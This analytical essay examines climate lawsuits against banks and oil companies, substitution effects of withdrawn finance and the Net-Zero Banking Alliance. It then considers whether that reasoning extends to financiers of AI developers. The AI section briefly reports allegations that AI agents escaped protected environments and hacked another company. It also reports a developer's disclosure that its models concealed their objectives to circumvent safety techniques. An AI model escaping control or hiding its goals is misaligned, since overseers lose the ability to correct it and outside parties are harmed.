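| A worldwide or sector average can determine one company's cut | A great deal, because the Court of Appeal refused to use such averages |
| An order is useful even if other companies take over the business | A great deal, because this is also why the scope 3 claim against Shell failed |
| ING knew of the danger and has no target for most of its financed emissions | Nothing, because these are facts about ING |

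If the Supreme Court upholds the appeal judgment in full, the demands for percentage cuts will be much harder to win. Milieudefensie would need to show that percentages too uncertain to impose on an oil company are certain enough to impose on a bank that finances hundreds of oil companies, as well as airlines and homes. Its best argument would be that ING already uses the IEA's net-zero scenario for many of its own targets. A Supreme Court ruling in Milieudefensie's favour would help it considerably, but the Amsterdam judges would still have to decide whether a lender has the same duty as a producer.

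A court could more easily order ING to stop financing companies with new oil and gas projects, because it would not have to set a percentage. As Chambers notes, this ban resembles what Milieudefensie wants in its second suit against Shell. The Court of Appeal expressed doubts about Shell's plans but left open whether new oil and gas fields conflict with the Paris Agreement, although Milieudefensie's *All legal documents of our Climate Case against ING* says the court found that they do. Milieudefensie would also have to explain what the ban would achieve if the companies can borrow elsewhere.

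The demand that ING ask its clients for climate plans relies least on the Shell ruling. It doesn't require a percentage or proof that other banks would refuse the same clients, and it fits well with the UN and OECD standards for lenders. On its own it would probably change little, because ING would not have to turn away a client whose plan was poor.

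## Does one contributor's share matter if others would take its place?

ING's lawyers argue that another bank would finance any client ING dropped. People often confuse this argument with the objection that a single bank's share of a global danger is too small to matter.

An answer to the objection that a contributor's share is too small to matter may not answer the objection that others would take its place. A household that turns off its gas boiler for good cuts only a minute fraction of the world's emissions, but the reduction is real because its neighbours don't turn up their heating in response. A big oil trader handles a noticeable fraction of the world's oil, but if it closed, other traders might sell almost all of the same barrels, and the reduction in emissions might be close to zero.

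### Is a small share a defence?

The Dutch state raised both objections against Urgenda, arguing that Dutch emissions were minimal compared with the world's and that the Netherlands could not solve the problem alone.

In *Urgenda v Netherlands* (2019), the Dutch Supreme Court rejected the defence that a country's share of emissions is too small to matter. The court started from the principle that countries must not harm one another, which makes each answerable for its own part of a shared harm. It quoted a UN commentary's example of several states polluting the same river, where each state answers for its own conduct. The court reasoned that accepting the defence would let any country escape responsibility by pointing to its small share or to other countries. It added that "no reduction is negligible", because every cut leaves more of the carbon budget unused.

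Part of this reasoning applies only to states, because it relies on climate treaties that companies did not sign. The other arguments work for companies too. A tonne of carbon emitted by a company uses up as much of the carbon budget as a tonne emitted by a country, and companies could just as easily use one another's emissions as an excuse for their own.

*Urgenda* is much less useful for deciding how much a company must do. The Dutch Supreme Court said that dividing up global emissions cuts is in principle a political matter, and that judges may set a minimum only in clear-cut cases. It considered the 25% minimum clear-cut because governments had repeatedly endorsed cuts of 25% to 40% for rich countries at climate conferences. No such agreement exists for oil companies or banks.

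Saúl Luciano Lliuya's German case against RWE suggests that another way to deal with small shares is to make contributors pay in proportion to them. Lliuya asked RWE for about €17,000, or 0.47% of the cost of protecting his house from the glacial lake, because researchers had attributed 0.47% of the world's industrial greenhouse gas emissions to the company.

In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court in Hamm accepted that a large emitter could in principle have to pay in proportion to its emissions, even for property on another continent. The claimant, Lliuya, lost because the court put the chance of a flood reaching his house within thirty years at only about 1%. The court's view on proportional liability therefore did not decide the outcome, and other courts need not follow it.

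Proportional liability would also be hard to use against anyone much smaller than RWE. Humanity has emitted roughly 2.4 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide since 1850, so a project that emitted 10 million tonnes would owe about €15 towards the same flood defences. Its total liability would be large only if a huge number of threatened households brought claims.

### The bandits and the beans

Philosophers use the term "the problem of many hands" for harm that results from many people's combined actions when no single action makes a noticeable difference. Jonathan Glover gave one of the best-known examples in 1975.

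In a thought experiment, 100 armed bandits raid a village of 100 people, and each bandit steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next week the bandits feel guilty, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can claim to have harmed nobody. But the bowls are empty again, and each bandit has eaten 100 beans, as before.

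Glover concluded that a harm too small to notice still counts and that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the villagers' hunger. Derek Parfit argued similarly in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

Not everyone accepts this for climate change. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued in 2005 that it is not wrong to take a petrol-hungry car for a Sunday drive, because the drive is neither necessary nor sufficient for any flood or heatwave. He thought people should press their governments to act instead.

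This argument is weak for large projects, even if it holds for drivers. A drive might emit 10 kilograms of carbon dioxide, while a project that emits 10 million tonnes emits a billion times as much. Warming also rises with total emissions, so there is no threshold below which a tonne has no effect. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at about $190. At that rate, 10 million tonnes does about $1.9 billion of damage, although it uses only 0.002% of the carbon budget for 1.5 °C that remained in 2020.

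But Glover's argument does not settle whether one contributor's share matters if someone else would take its place. Suppose another bandit is waiting outside the village and will replace anyone who goes home. Then the villagers lose every bean whatever a single bandit decides. Most people would still blame a bandit who joined the raid, but they would need a different reason, such as that stealing is wrong even when it makes no difference to the victim.

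### Would someone else do it anyway?

Bernard Williams offered a similar case in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job and develop the weapons sooner. Williams thought George could still reasonably refuse, because people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves.

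This reply applies only partly to banks. Staff and depositors may not want to be involved in new oil fields, and a bank can respect that. But lending to an oil company is legal, and a claimant who calls it wrong regardless of its effects assumes what the court has to decide. The reply works better for lending that is clearly wrongful on other grounds, such as a loan to a cattle company that the bank knows uses forced labour.

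Judges have mostly treated substitution as a question of evidence. In *Urgenda*, the state argued that Dutch cuts would be pointless because, under the EU's emissions trading system, which caps total emissions, other countries could use the allowances that Dutch companies no longer needed. It also warned that companies would move production abroad. According to the Dutch Supreme Court's summary, the appeal judges replied that other EU countries had their own duty to cut emissions and that nobody could simply assume they would do less. They also found that the state had not substantiated the risk of companies moving abroad.

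In the *Shell* case, by contrast, the claim for cuts to scope 3 emissions failed partly because Milieudefensie had not shown that limiting one company's sales would reduce emissions. In *Urgenda*, the state had to supply the evidence, and it lost because it had not proved that other emitters would offset its cuts. This difference in the burden of proof helps reconcile the two outcomes. In a suit against a bank, the result could depend heavily on which side carries that burden, since neither can easily prove what other lenders would have done.

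The Supreme Court's remark about negligible reductions does not help if another emitter uses the room that one contributor leaves in the carbon budget, because no extra room then remains.

The appeal judges in *Urgenda* argued more convincingly that if each state could excuse itself because others would not act, nobody threatened by climate change would have an effective remedy, since the claimant could not bring every state before a Dutch court. Banks could escape their duty in the same way if each could excuse itself because others would lend. This is a good reason to hold that a bank still has a duty even if other lenders would replace it, but a weaker reason to order a particular bank to withdraw, because the order might still achieve nothing.

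Whether others would replace a company's contribution also depends on what the company does. TotalEnergies' lawyers told the Paris court that if the company shut all its French petrol stations, drivers would fill up elsewhere, according to Insurance Journal's *TotalEnergies Asked to End Oil and Gas Exploration in Paris Lawsuit* (2026). That is very likely true, but replacement is less obvious for an oil field, because a rival would have to find and develop other oil, often at a higher cost.

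### How much would a withdrawn loan save?

A made-up example shows how much the answer can vary. A new oil project costs €1 billion and would emit 10 Mt over its life, including emissions from burning the oil. A bank plans to lend €200 million, a fifth of the cost, so 2 Mt is attributed to it, but the bank then withdraws.

1. Other lenders replace 80% of the loan, or €160 million. The project is €40 million short, which is 4% of its cost.
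2. If output scales with funding, the project produces 4% less oil, and its emissions fall by 0.4 Mt.
3. Rival producers make up half of the missing oil, with the same emissions per barrel. That adds 0.2 Mt elsewhere.

The withdrawal therefore saves 0.2 Mt, a tenth of the amount attributed to the bank. As a formula:

*emissions saved = attributed emissions × (1 − share of loan replaced) × (1 − share of lost output replaced)*

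The bank's accounts would show a fall of 2 Mt, but only 0.2 Mt would stay out of the atmosphere. Of the rest, 1.6 Mt would move to the new lenders' accounts and rival producers would emit 0.2 Mt.

The 80% and the half are assumptions, and the result changes a lot with them:

| Change to the example | Emissions saved |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.2 Mt |
| Nobody replaces the loan | 1 Mt |
| Others replace 95% of the loan | 0.05 Mt |
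| Others replace the whole loan | 0 |
| Rivals make up none of the lost oil | 0.4 Mt |
| Rivals make up 90% of the lost oil | 0.04 Mt |
| Rivals make up half, with twice the emissions per barrel | 0 |
| The project needs the full €1 billion, and there is an 80% chance that others replace the whole loan | 1 Mt on average |

The last row drops the assumption that output scales with funding, because a developer usually can't build 96% of an oil platform. The withdrawal saves nothing if other lenders replace the money, but if they don't, the project collapses and saves 5 Mt, after allowing for rivals producing half of the lost oil. With a one-in-five chance of collapse, the withdrawal saves 1 Mt on average, five times the original result, even though other lenders are just as keen to lend.

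The example supports both sides in part. ING is right that a bank's reported emissions may fall by much more than actual emissions do. But the saving disappears only if substitution is complete at one stage or the other, or if the replacement oil is dirtier. Even 0.2 Mt of emissions would do about $38 million of damage at the American agency's price.

### What happened when banks left coal

The best evidence that withdrawal can work comes from coal. Many banks have adopted exit policies that limit or end their financing of coal mines and coal power. *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* (Green and Vallee, 2024) scores the strength of these policies worldwide and examines what happened to the banks' clients.

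The main difficulty is that a coal company may borrow less because it wants less money, not because banks refuse to lend. To separate these causes, Green and Vallee used companies' relationships with banks from before the policies existed. For example, one coal company may have long borrowed from a bank that later adopted a strict policy, and another in the same country from a bank that never did. If the first then raises less debt than the second, the policy is the likely reason.

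A company with one standard deviation more exposure to exit policies, a substantial difference within the sample, issued 20% less debt a year. Small companies, mining companies and those that did little besides coal were affected most. Green and Vallee found little evidence that companies replaced the money with loans from other banks or by selling shares. The finance chief of Whitehaven Coal, an Australian miner, said in 2020 that its banks supported it well, but by 2023 complained that outside funding was getting harder to attract.

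Power stations whose owners were more exposed to the policies were also more likely to close after 2015, and those that stayed open emitted less. Green and Vallee roughly estimated that the policies had cut emissions by a billion tonnes between 2015 and 2021. The journal version of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, published in 2025, lowers the estimate to 0.62 billion tonnes, about 1.5% of a year's global carbon dioxide emissions.

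This is strong evidence against the claim that another lender always replaces one that withdraws, but weaker evidence about whether other power stations replace the lost output. The study compares exposed companies with less exposed ones in the same country, and the less exposed ones may generate some of the electricity that the others no longer produce. The comparison could then overstate the effect on total emissions.

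Exit policies have also failed elsewhere. Green and Vallee discuss a study by Haushalter and colleagues, which found that banks with policies against mountaintop removal, a destructive form of coal mining, did not reduce lending to the targeted companies. They also discuss a study by Sachdeva and colleagues of Operation Choke Point, in which the US Department of Justice pressured banks to drop certain businesses. The businesses fully replaced the lost loans, because few banks were involved. The banks that left coal, by contrast, had supplied about 60% of the industry's debt.

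### Coal finance has moved as well as shrunk

Newer figures show that the retreat from coal is far from global. The German campaign group Urgewald tracked loans and underwriting by 744 commercial banks. It found that coal finance stayed roughly flat between 2022 and 2025, at around $117 billion a year (Urgewald's *A growing rift in the finance industry* (2026)). Some of the changes behind that average were large:

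| Banks based in | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | $4.8 billion | $2.6 billion | −46% |
| Malaysia | $747 million | $92 million | −88% |
| Japan | $8.7 billion | $6.8 billion | −20% |
| United States | $13.6 billion | $16.7 billion | +23% |
| China | $69 billion | $75 billion | +8% |
| Indonesia | $1.4 billion | $2.3 billion | +64% |

In Indonesia, these totals partly reflect substitution. Urgewald says that Indonesian banks are trying to fill the gap left by international banks that will no longer fund new coal projects. But 99% of Chinese banks' coal finance goes to companies in China. Most of the growth in that finance probably reflects China's own demand for power, which would have existed whatever European banks did.

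Bank policies don't explain all of the falls either. Coal finance from Indian banks dropped by 19%, though only two of the country's thirty largest banks had explicit policies to exclude or phase out coal. Urgewald thinks solar and wind power are the likely reason for the drop. Unlike Green and Vallee's study, these figures can't separate the effect of a bank's policy from a fall in demand.

More than 400 financial institutions now restrict coal finance or investment, but companies announced 257 new coal projects over the past year, while 76 were shelved or cancelled in 2025, according to Urgewald's *The Global Coal Exit List 2026* (2026). Chinese companies account for 70% of the planned coal power capacity. The world added nearly 100 gigawatts of coal power in 2025, although coal plants overall generated less electricity (Lempriere, *New coal plants hit ‘10-year’ global high in 2025*, 2026).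 Exit policies may therefore have closed plants in some countries without preventing construction in China, whose banks never stopped financing coal.

### Pledges without withdrawal

A bank can also make a climate pledge and keep lending as before. In *Business as Usual*, Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez (2024) looked for changes at European banks that had joined the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, whose members promised to align their loans and investments with net-zero emissions by 2050.

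The study used the European Central Bank's register of company loans, which covers nearly all business lending in the euro area. It compared lending before and after a bank joined the pledge, between members and non-members, and between sectors that members had targeted and those they had not. This guards against mistaking a general decline in lending to a sector such as steel for an effect of the pledge.

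They found no sign that members cut back. The estimates were precise enough to rule out a reduction of more than 2.6% in the targeted sectors, or more than 4% in mining, which includes oil and gas extraction. Members did not charge polluting companies higher interest rates or expand their funding of renewable power projects faster than other banks did.

Banks often say they would rather keep lending to clients and persuade them to change. Sastry and colleagues also tested whether this works. Companies that borrowed from members were no more likely to set climate targets after their bank joined, and they did not significantly reduce the emissions they had to report under the EU's emissions trading system. Members did get better ratings for environmental and social conduct.

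The study covers only the first few years after the alliance began in 2021, and many of the pledges were for 2030, so some effects may have come later. It also can't show whether other lenders would replace banks that withdrew, because the banks had not withdrawn. Together with the coal study, it suggests that a precise policy against a particular activity has much more effect than a broad promise about 2050.

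### Why coal is a poor guide to oil

Green and Vallee chose coal because they expected withdrawing finance to work best there. Coal mines and power stations need a lot of money up front and earn it back over decades, so their owners depend heavily on debt that banks provide or arrange. Changing banks is slow and expensive because a new lender has to learn about the company and the asset.

A large oil company is in a much stronger position. It can pay for a new field with revenue from oil it already produces, issue bonds to investors around the world, or cut its dividend. Fewer banks have stopped lending to oil companies, so more remain to replace one that does.

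What replaces the lost output also matters. Green and Vallee point out that no substitute for coal emits more carbon, so if a coal plant closes, the electricity that replaces it is usually cleaner. If one company doesn't produce a barrel of oil, another may produce a very similar barrel instead. In the worked example's terms, oil probably has higher replacement rates than coal at both stages. This is an inference from how the two industries work, since no study described here measures those rates for oil.

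The kind of loan makes a similar difference. In project finance, lenders are repaid from the income of one mine or power station, and often few banks specialise in such lending. If one withdraws, the developer may not find a replacement. But a big oil company that loses a €200 million general-purpose loan might postpone a share buyback and drill as planned.

But a general loan is not always easy to replace. A small company that only mines coal has no other business to draw on, and Green and Vallee found larger effects for such companies. Judges assessing whether withdrawal would achieve anything should therefore consider the borrower's alternatives as well as the type of loan.

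### The rise and fall of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

If other lenders would replace most of the money one bank withdraws, banks can have more effect by withdrawing together. In the worked example, suppose that five banks each planned to lend €200 million and all five withdraw. Because the most likely replacements have also withdrawn, outsiders might replace only 40% of the money instead of 80%. The saving would be 10 Mt × 60% × 50%, or 3 Mt. Under the original assumptions, five banks that each left alone would save 1 Mt in total.

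The Net-Zero Banking Alliance was the largest attempt to get banks to act together on climate change. It began in 2021 with support from the UN Environment Programme and had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). By early 2024 its members held more than 40% of the world's banking assets. They had to set targets within 18 months of joining, but they chose which sectors the targets covered, and the alliance did not require them to stop financing new oil fields. A bank that failed to report its progress risked little more than expulsion.

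Members began to leave the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in late 2024, after Donald Trump won the US presidential election. Six large American banks left first, followed by Canadian and Japanese banks. Some US lawmakers alleged that membership broke antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Singapore Law Watch's *Regulators, industry groups may need to fill gap* reports that banks feared lawsuits and that the alliance relaxed its membership rules in 2025 to try to stay relevant. That August, its leaders proposed replacing membership with published guidance (Net-Zero Banking Alliance, 2025). The remaining members voted to shut it down, and it closed on 3 October, as Insurance Journal reported.

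A joint refusal to lend is more effective than one lender's refusal because it leaves the borrower with fewer alternatives, but competition law exists partly to stop companies from limiting their customers' alternatives in this way. The antitrust allegation was harder to justify against this alliance, whose members set their own targets and, according to evidence from Sastry and colleagues, did not cut their lending.

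Many banks have weakened their climate plans since. The TPI Centre, a research group at the London School of Economics, assessed 36 large banks and found that their ambition had fallen overall in the past three years, with some cancelling targets and policies. TPI Centre's *State of the Banking Transition 2026* (2026) reports that in 2026, none of the banks it had assessed throughout that period set new targets for 2030. Coal policies have lasted better. A campaigner quoted by Urgewald says the vast majority of banks that left the alliance have kept theirs, though Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase dropped their restrictions.

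### Did bank lending to fossil fuels fall?

The 65 largest banks provided $906 billion to fossil fuel companies in 2025, according to ESG Dive's summary of a survey by campaign groups. This was up 8% from $842.6 billion in 2024 and was the second increase in a row. Finance for companies expanding fossil fuel production or infrastructure rose by 27%. Only 26 of the 65 banks cut their total, according to Terra Daily's *Banks ramped up fossil fuel investment in 2025*.

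The survey, Banking on Climate Chaos (2026), measures the money provided each year, so it does not show how much oil or coal that money helped to produce.

Another campaign study, Banking on Business as Usual (2026), found that between 2021 and 2025 the same number of banks put $4,184 billion into fossil fuels and $2,497 billion into sustainable power, or about 60 cents for every fossil fuel dollar. The yearly ratio rose from 52 cents to 72 cents. Finance for both fell until 2023 and then recovered to its 2021 level, which suggests that general conditions in the energy and credit markets explain much of the movement.

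Fossil fuel finance began to recover in 2024, when most of the alliance's members had not yet left, so the end of the alliance can't explain the recovery. The alliance may still have had some effect, since lending might have risen faster without it. But the totals show no sign that voluntary coordination restrained banks once fossil fuel finance became attractive again.

### Which duties survive substitution?

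The case for a duty to disclose holds even if other lenders would replace every loan a bank refused. Disclosure lets investors, regulators and courts see what a bank finances, and that information is no less useful because another bank is willing to lend. If several banks report in the same way, outsiders can also see whether a loan has ended or moved to another bank. However, disclosure alone does not require a bank to change what it finances.

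The objection that others would take a bank's place only partly undermines a duty to engage with clients, because a bank can engage without leaving. But a client that can easily find another lender can also ignore this one's conditions. Engagement is most promising where the change would cost the client less than switching banks, such as repairing methane leaks. It is unlikely to persuade an oil company to give up a profitable field. The poor results that Sastry and colleagues found are a reason to require specific conditions and deadlines in loan contracts, not just meetings.

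The more willing other lenders are to step in, the more important a duty to seek joint action becomes, because joint action directly reduces this substitution. A court could reasonably expect a bank to raise climate conditions with the other banks in a shared loan, where lenders already negotiate terms together. A court would find it harder to order a bank to organise an industry-wide boycott, because of antitrust law and because the bank cannot make its rivals agree. Legislators can avoid both problems with a rule that binds every lender in their market, although foreign lenders may still step in.

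A duty to refuse finance is easiest to defend when a project has few other possible lenders, or when the conduct is wrongful whoever finances it. The hardest duty to defend is one that requires a single bank to cut its financed emissions by a fixed percentage solely for the effect on the climate, because the bank could meet the target by selling its loans to a competitor.

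## Would the same reasoning reach those who finance advanced AI?

The climate cases were about oil, gas, coal, cars and the banks that finance them. Several lawsuits now allege that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, but the main ones target the companies that build the models, not those that fund them. Apart from a few publications that compare AI with climate change directly, anything said about how the climate rulings would apply to AI's financiers is inference.

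### A danger to everyone from a few companies

One form of the danger is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and people cannot stop it. The other is mass-casualty misuse, in which someone uses a model, for example, to make a biological weapon or attack power and water supplies.

Small losses of control have already happened. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped from OpenAI's protected environments in July 2026 and hacked another company's platform, and OpenAI noticed days later. That is one side's account in a lawsuit, but the Associated Press report *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) also describes an OpenAI system hacking another AI company on its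 own that month.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts how likely catastrophic outcomes were, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. On average, the experts gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would lead to such an outcome between late 2025 and late 2030 if companies and governments carried on as before. The researchers warn that these figures summarise beliefs and are not measured frequencies. The financial threshold is also fairly low, since a single very destructive hurricane can cost $100 billion.

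Like climate change, an engineered pandemic would threaten people who had never dealt with the company involved. But while no oil company could change the climate alone, a single AI developer could, in principle, cause a catastrophe. If its model escaped and killed a million people, the developer would look much more like the chemical works that poisoned the river than like an oil company, and its investors would look like the bank that financed the works.

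Competition between developers is a better example of a diffuse global risk. If one company releases models faster, its rivals have a reason to shorten their testing, and investors who want quick growth add to the pressure. No single company controls this competition. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from these "competitive dynamics" at 16.6%.

### How well do the climate arguments fit?

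The climate claimants relied on several facts that have no close equivalent in AI:

| What the climate cases relied on | Climate change | Catastrophic risk from AI |
|---|---|---|
| A unit of measure | Tonnes of carbon dioxide | None |
| An agreed limit | The temperature goals of the Paris Agreement | No treaty sets one |
| Scientific consensus on the cause | Very strong | Experts disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is |
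| Harm from the product's normal use | Burning fuel always emits carbon dioxide | Most uses of a model cause no catastrophe |
| Number of contributors | Millions | A few frontier AI developers, and anyone who might misuse their models |
| The financier's influence | Often small, especially over large oil companies | Considerable for some business partners, tiny for many shareholders |

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares AI with climate change as a problem for governments. Both require international coordination, and both set immediate economic interests against collective safety. But according to the paper, AI develops faster, involves more diverse actors and has more immediate consequences for competition. The actors are more diverse among the people and companies who use AI, but less diverse among those who develop it at the frontier, which makes it easier to hold a particular company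 or its backers to account.

The disagreement over likelihood is a bigger obstacle. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance that AI will cause human extinction this century at about 3%. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. These estimates concern AI as a whole, so they don't show how much any one developer adds to the danger.

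*Corporate defences in climate litigation* (2026) lists six defences that companies use in climate cases, including diffused responsibility, scientific uncertainty and market substitution. AI financiers could try all three. Diffused responsibility would be a weaker defence than it was for Shell, because so few companies develop frontier AI. Scientific uncertainty would be a much better defence. The Hague Court of Appeal was sure that carbon dioxide is dangerous and unsure only about how far Shell had to cut its emissions, whereas a judge in an AI case would face uncertainty about both the danger and the remedy.

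Claimants would find it easier than in climate cases to prove that a financier knew about the danger. Milieudefensie relies on an internal ING report from 2007 to show what the bank knew about climate change. Anthropic's investors were warned in the prospectus for its shares. Nolan reports that the prospectus describes "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that about 94 of its roughly 300 pages cover threats to the business. An investor who has read that can hardly call a catastrophe unforeseeable, although a warning doesn't prove that one is likely.

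The difference in normal use matters for misuse in particular. The Paris judges linked TotalEnergies to its customers' emissions because someone will inevitably burn any oil that reaches the market. Someone who buys access to an AI model will probably use it to write emails or software, and a catastrophe would require a criminal to choose to cause one. Loss of control, by contrast, can begin on the developer's own computers, before there are any customers. A claimant who focused on loss of control could therefore avoid the argument about customers that TotalEnergies is making in its appeal.

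### 0.4% of what?

The first half of the attribution formula, the investor's share of a company's funding, works just as well for AI. An investor that holds $2 billion of a developer worth $500 billion has an attribution factor of 0.4%. But the formula then multiplies that factor by the company's emissions in tonnes, and AI risk has no equivalent measure.

The obvious replacement is the chance of a catastrophe that the developer adds over, say, ten years. Suppose estimates of that chance run from 0.001% to 1%. The investor's share then runs from 0.000004% to 0.004%, or from 4 in 100 million to 4 in 100,000. One could also convert these chances into expected deaths, the average number over many imagined repetitions of the same decade:

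| Chance the developer adds | The investor's 0.4% share | Expected deaths if a catastrophe kills 1 million | Expected deaths if it kills all 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.000004% | 0.04 | 320 |
| 0.1% | 0.0004% | 4 | 32,000 |
| 1% | 0.004% | 40 | 320,000 |

The result varies by a factor of a thousand within each column and eight million across the table. Estimates of an oil company's emissions can be poor, but they are much less uncertain than this. The Hague Court of Appeal refused to choose a percentage for Shell from estimates that differed far less, so it would be very unlikely to choose a row from this table.

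People disagree even about whether an AI developer raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe, and measuring its output cannot settle the question. Burning an oil field's oil always adds carbon dioxide to the air, but an AI developer may argue that it makes the world safer, because it does safety research and a more reckless company would otherwise lead the field. If that were true, its added chance of catastrophe would be negative, and the formula would credit its investors with saving lives. If the developer had instead sped up the race, the added chance would be positive and perhaps large.

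The formula would also keep the same flaw, because the investor's factor would fall whenever the developer's value rose, even if the developer's models had become more dangerous.

### Compute, capabilities and legal definitions

The closest equivalent in AI to a tonne of emissions is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It can be counted, and some laws already refer to it. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A California law of 2025 sets its threshold for a "frontier model" at 10^26.

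If an investor multiplied 10^26 operations by 0.4%, the result, 4 × 10^23, would mean very little. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in what they can do and how well their developers guard them. Better training methods also let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Compute is more useful for deciding which companies an investor should examine first, which is roughly how the two laws use it.

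Capability thresholds track the danger more closely. Several developers have published policies that name abilities a model should not have without stronger safeguards, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. Investors could use these thresholds as banks use PACTA, to compare a company's plans with a benchmark without calculating their own share of the risk.

Testing is the weak point. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors its models had become better at circumventing some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". An investor would also rely on thresholds the developers chose themselves.

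Legislators have begun to define the harm too. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The expert survey's definition requires 20,000 times as many deaths. The California definition covers incidents in which a model helps someone with weapons of mass destruction or evades its developer's control. A statutory definition spares judges from deciding which harms are serious enough, but it doesn't show how likely those harms are.

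The EU's AI Act regulates "systemic risk" from the most capable models, and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that the term includes AI's contribution to climate change through its use of energy and water. Under a definition that broad, a developer could focus on cutting electricity use and still claim to be addressing systemic risk. A financier's duty would therefore need to refer explicitly to loss of control and mass-casualty misuse.

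### Financiers with names

Claimants benefit greatly from the small number of developers, because they can often tell who funds each one and on what terms. When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*). Nvidia, Microsoft and several other chip companies joined Google in buying a further $26 billion of shares privately.

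Campaigners could not see all of BNP Paribas's loans, but Anthropic had to file many of its financing contracts with the US securities regulator. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that these contracts include the terms on which Broadcom, Google and Amazon provide money, although Anthropic blacked out many of the figures. Privately held developers disclose much less.

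But a named financier may have little influence. Anthropic's founders hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and public shareholders have the rest. A separate trust elects a majority of the board. Public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" they vote on, according to the prospectus, as quoted in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Their votes would affect the outcome if most of the founders could not agree, because the founders' votes would then be divided in the same proportions as the public's. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes except where the law requires them.

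### A lender, a shareholder and a cloud partner

No court has applied the French test of causal link and influence to a bank or an investor in AI, and the vigilance law covers only large companies based in France. The examples below come from American companies because their contract terms are public, but a French bank or insurer with similar contracts would face the same questions.

| Financier | Causal link to the danger | Influence over the developer |
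|---|---|---|
| Lender that pays for computing power | Fairly close, but a catastrophe is far from inevitable | Considerable until it provides the money |
| Minority shareholder that buys on the stock market | Weak, because the money goes to the previous owner | Almost none at Anthropic |
| Cloud partner that also invests | Closest, because it supplies the computers and helps to sell the models | Considerable through contracts, even without votes |

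Broadcom, for example, has agreed to provide up to $42 billion through notes that Anthropic can use only to pay rent on computer chips. This resembles a loan for a particular oil field more than a general corporate loan, because the lender knows exactly what its money buys. But the chips may be used mostly to answer customers' questions, while the oil from a field will be burned. A strict reading of the Paris judgment, which relied on inevitability, would therefore exclude Broadcom. Under a looser reading, the test would be whether the loan makes the dangerous activity possible, and this loan clearly helps do that.

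The minority shareholder has the best defence. If it buys $2 billion of existing shares, the developer receives no money, and at Anthropic the shareholder's vote would change very little. A pension fund that bought the same shares in the public offering provided new money, but the underwriters could probably have found another buyer.

Under the OECD texts, however, an investor with too little leverage should seek more, so lack of influence is only a partial excuse. An investor who knowingly buys shares that carry almost no power has also chosen that position. Such an investor should have asked for safety commitments before the purchase, when the developer wanted the money.

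A cloud partner is in a much more difficult position. Amazon and Google own part of Anthropic, rent it computers and help sell its products. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the marketplaces of cloud companies, which keep a fee from those sales. Lichtenberg adds that Amazon and Google also sell competing models, so a safety demand from either could look like an attempt to hold back a rival.

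The French vigilance law might reach an AI developer's cloud partner through its coverage of suppliers. A bank's borrower is not one of the suppliers covered, but a developer whose models a cloud company resells arguably is. A large French cloud company's vigilance plan could then have to cover dangers connected with those models, even if the appeal judges decide that the law leaves out customers. Much would depend on whether the cloud company buys and resells the models or only runs the marketplace.

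The OECD's three degrees of involvement support the same conclusion, because a financier can contribute to harm by giving a company an incentive to cause it. Rijo found that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. If Anthropic skipped safety tests to reach a target and receive the money, a claimant could compare Google to the OECD's hypothetical bank that made cost-cutting a condition of its loan. No public evidence shows that this has happened, and the targets are secret.

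### A duty without a number

The Dutch duty of care is more flexible, and the Shell appeal is more useful for AI than it may look. Giabardo (2024) stresses in *Expert highlights corporate climate responsibility and limits of litigation* that the appeal judges left the duty itself in place when they overturned the 45% order.

That duty grows with a company's contribution and its power to act, so a cloud partner would owe much more than a small shareholder. A lender's duty would be greatest before it paid out the loan. All three could point out that there is no consensus on how likely a catastrophe is, and a Dutch court might conclude that the danger was still too speculative to create any duty. The claimants would probably respond by citing the developers' own warnings and the right to life.

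Courts could not set investors a numerical target for reducing AI risk. Dietz (2026), in *Translating climate science into legal standards*, observes that courts have applied the results of climate models to governments but appear to struggle to apply them to individual companies. AI has no comparable model, so a claimant who asked a judge to make an investor cut its "financed AI risk" by 45% would fail at the first step.

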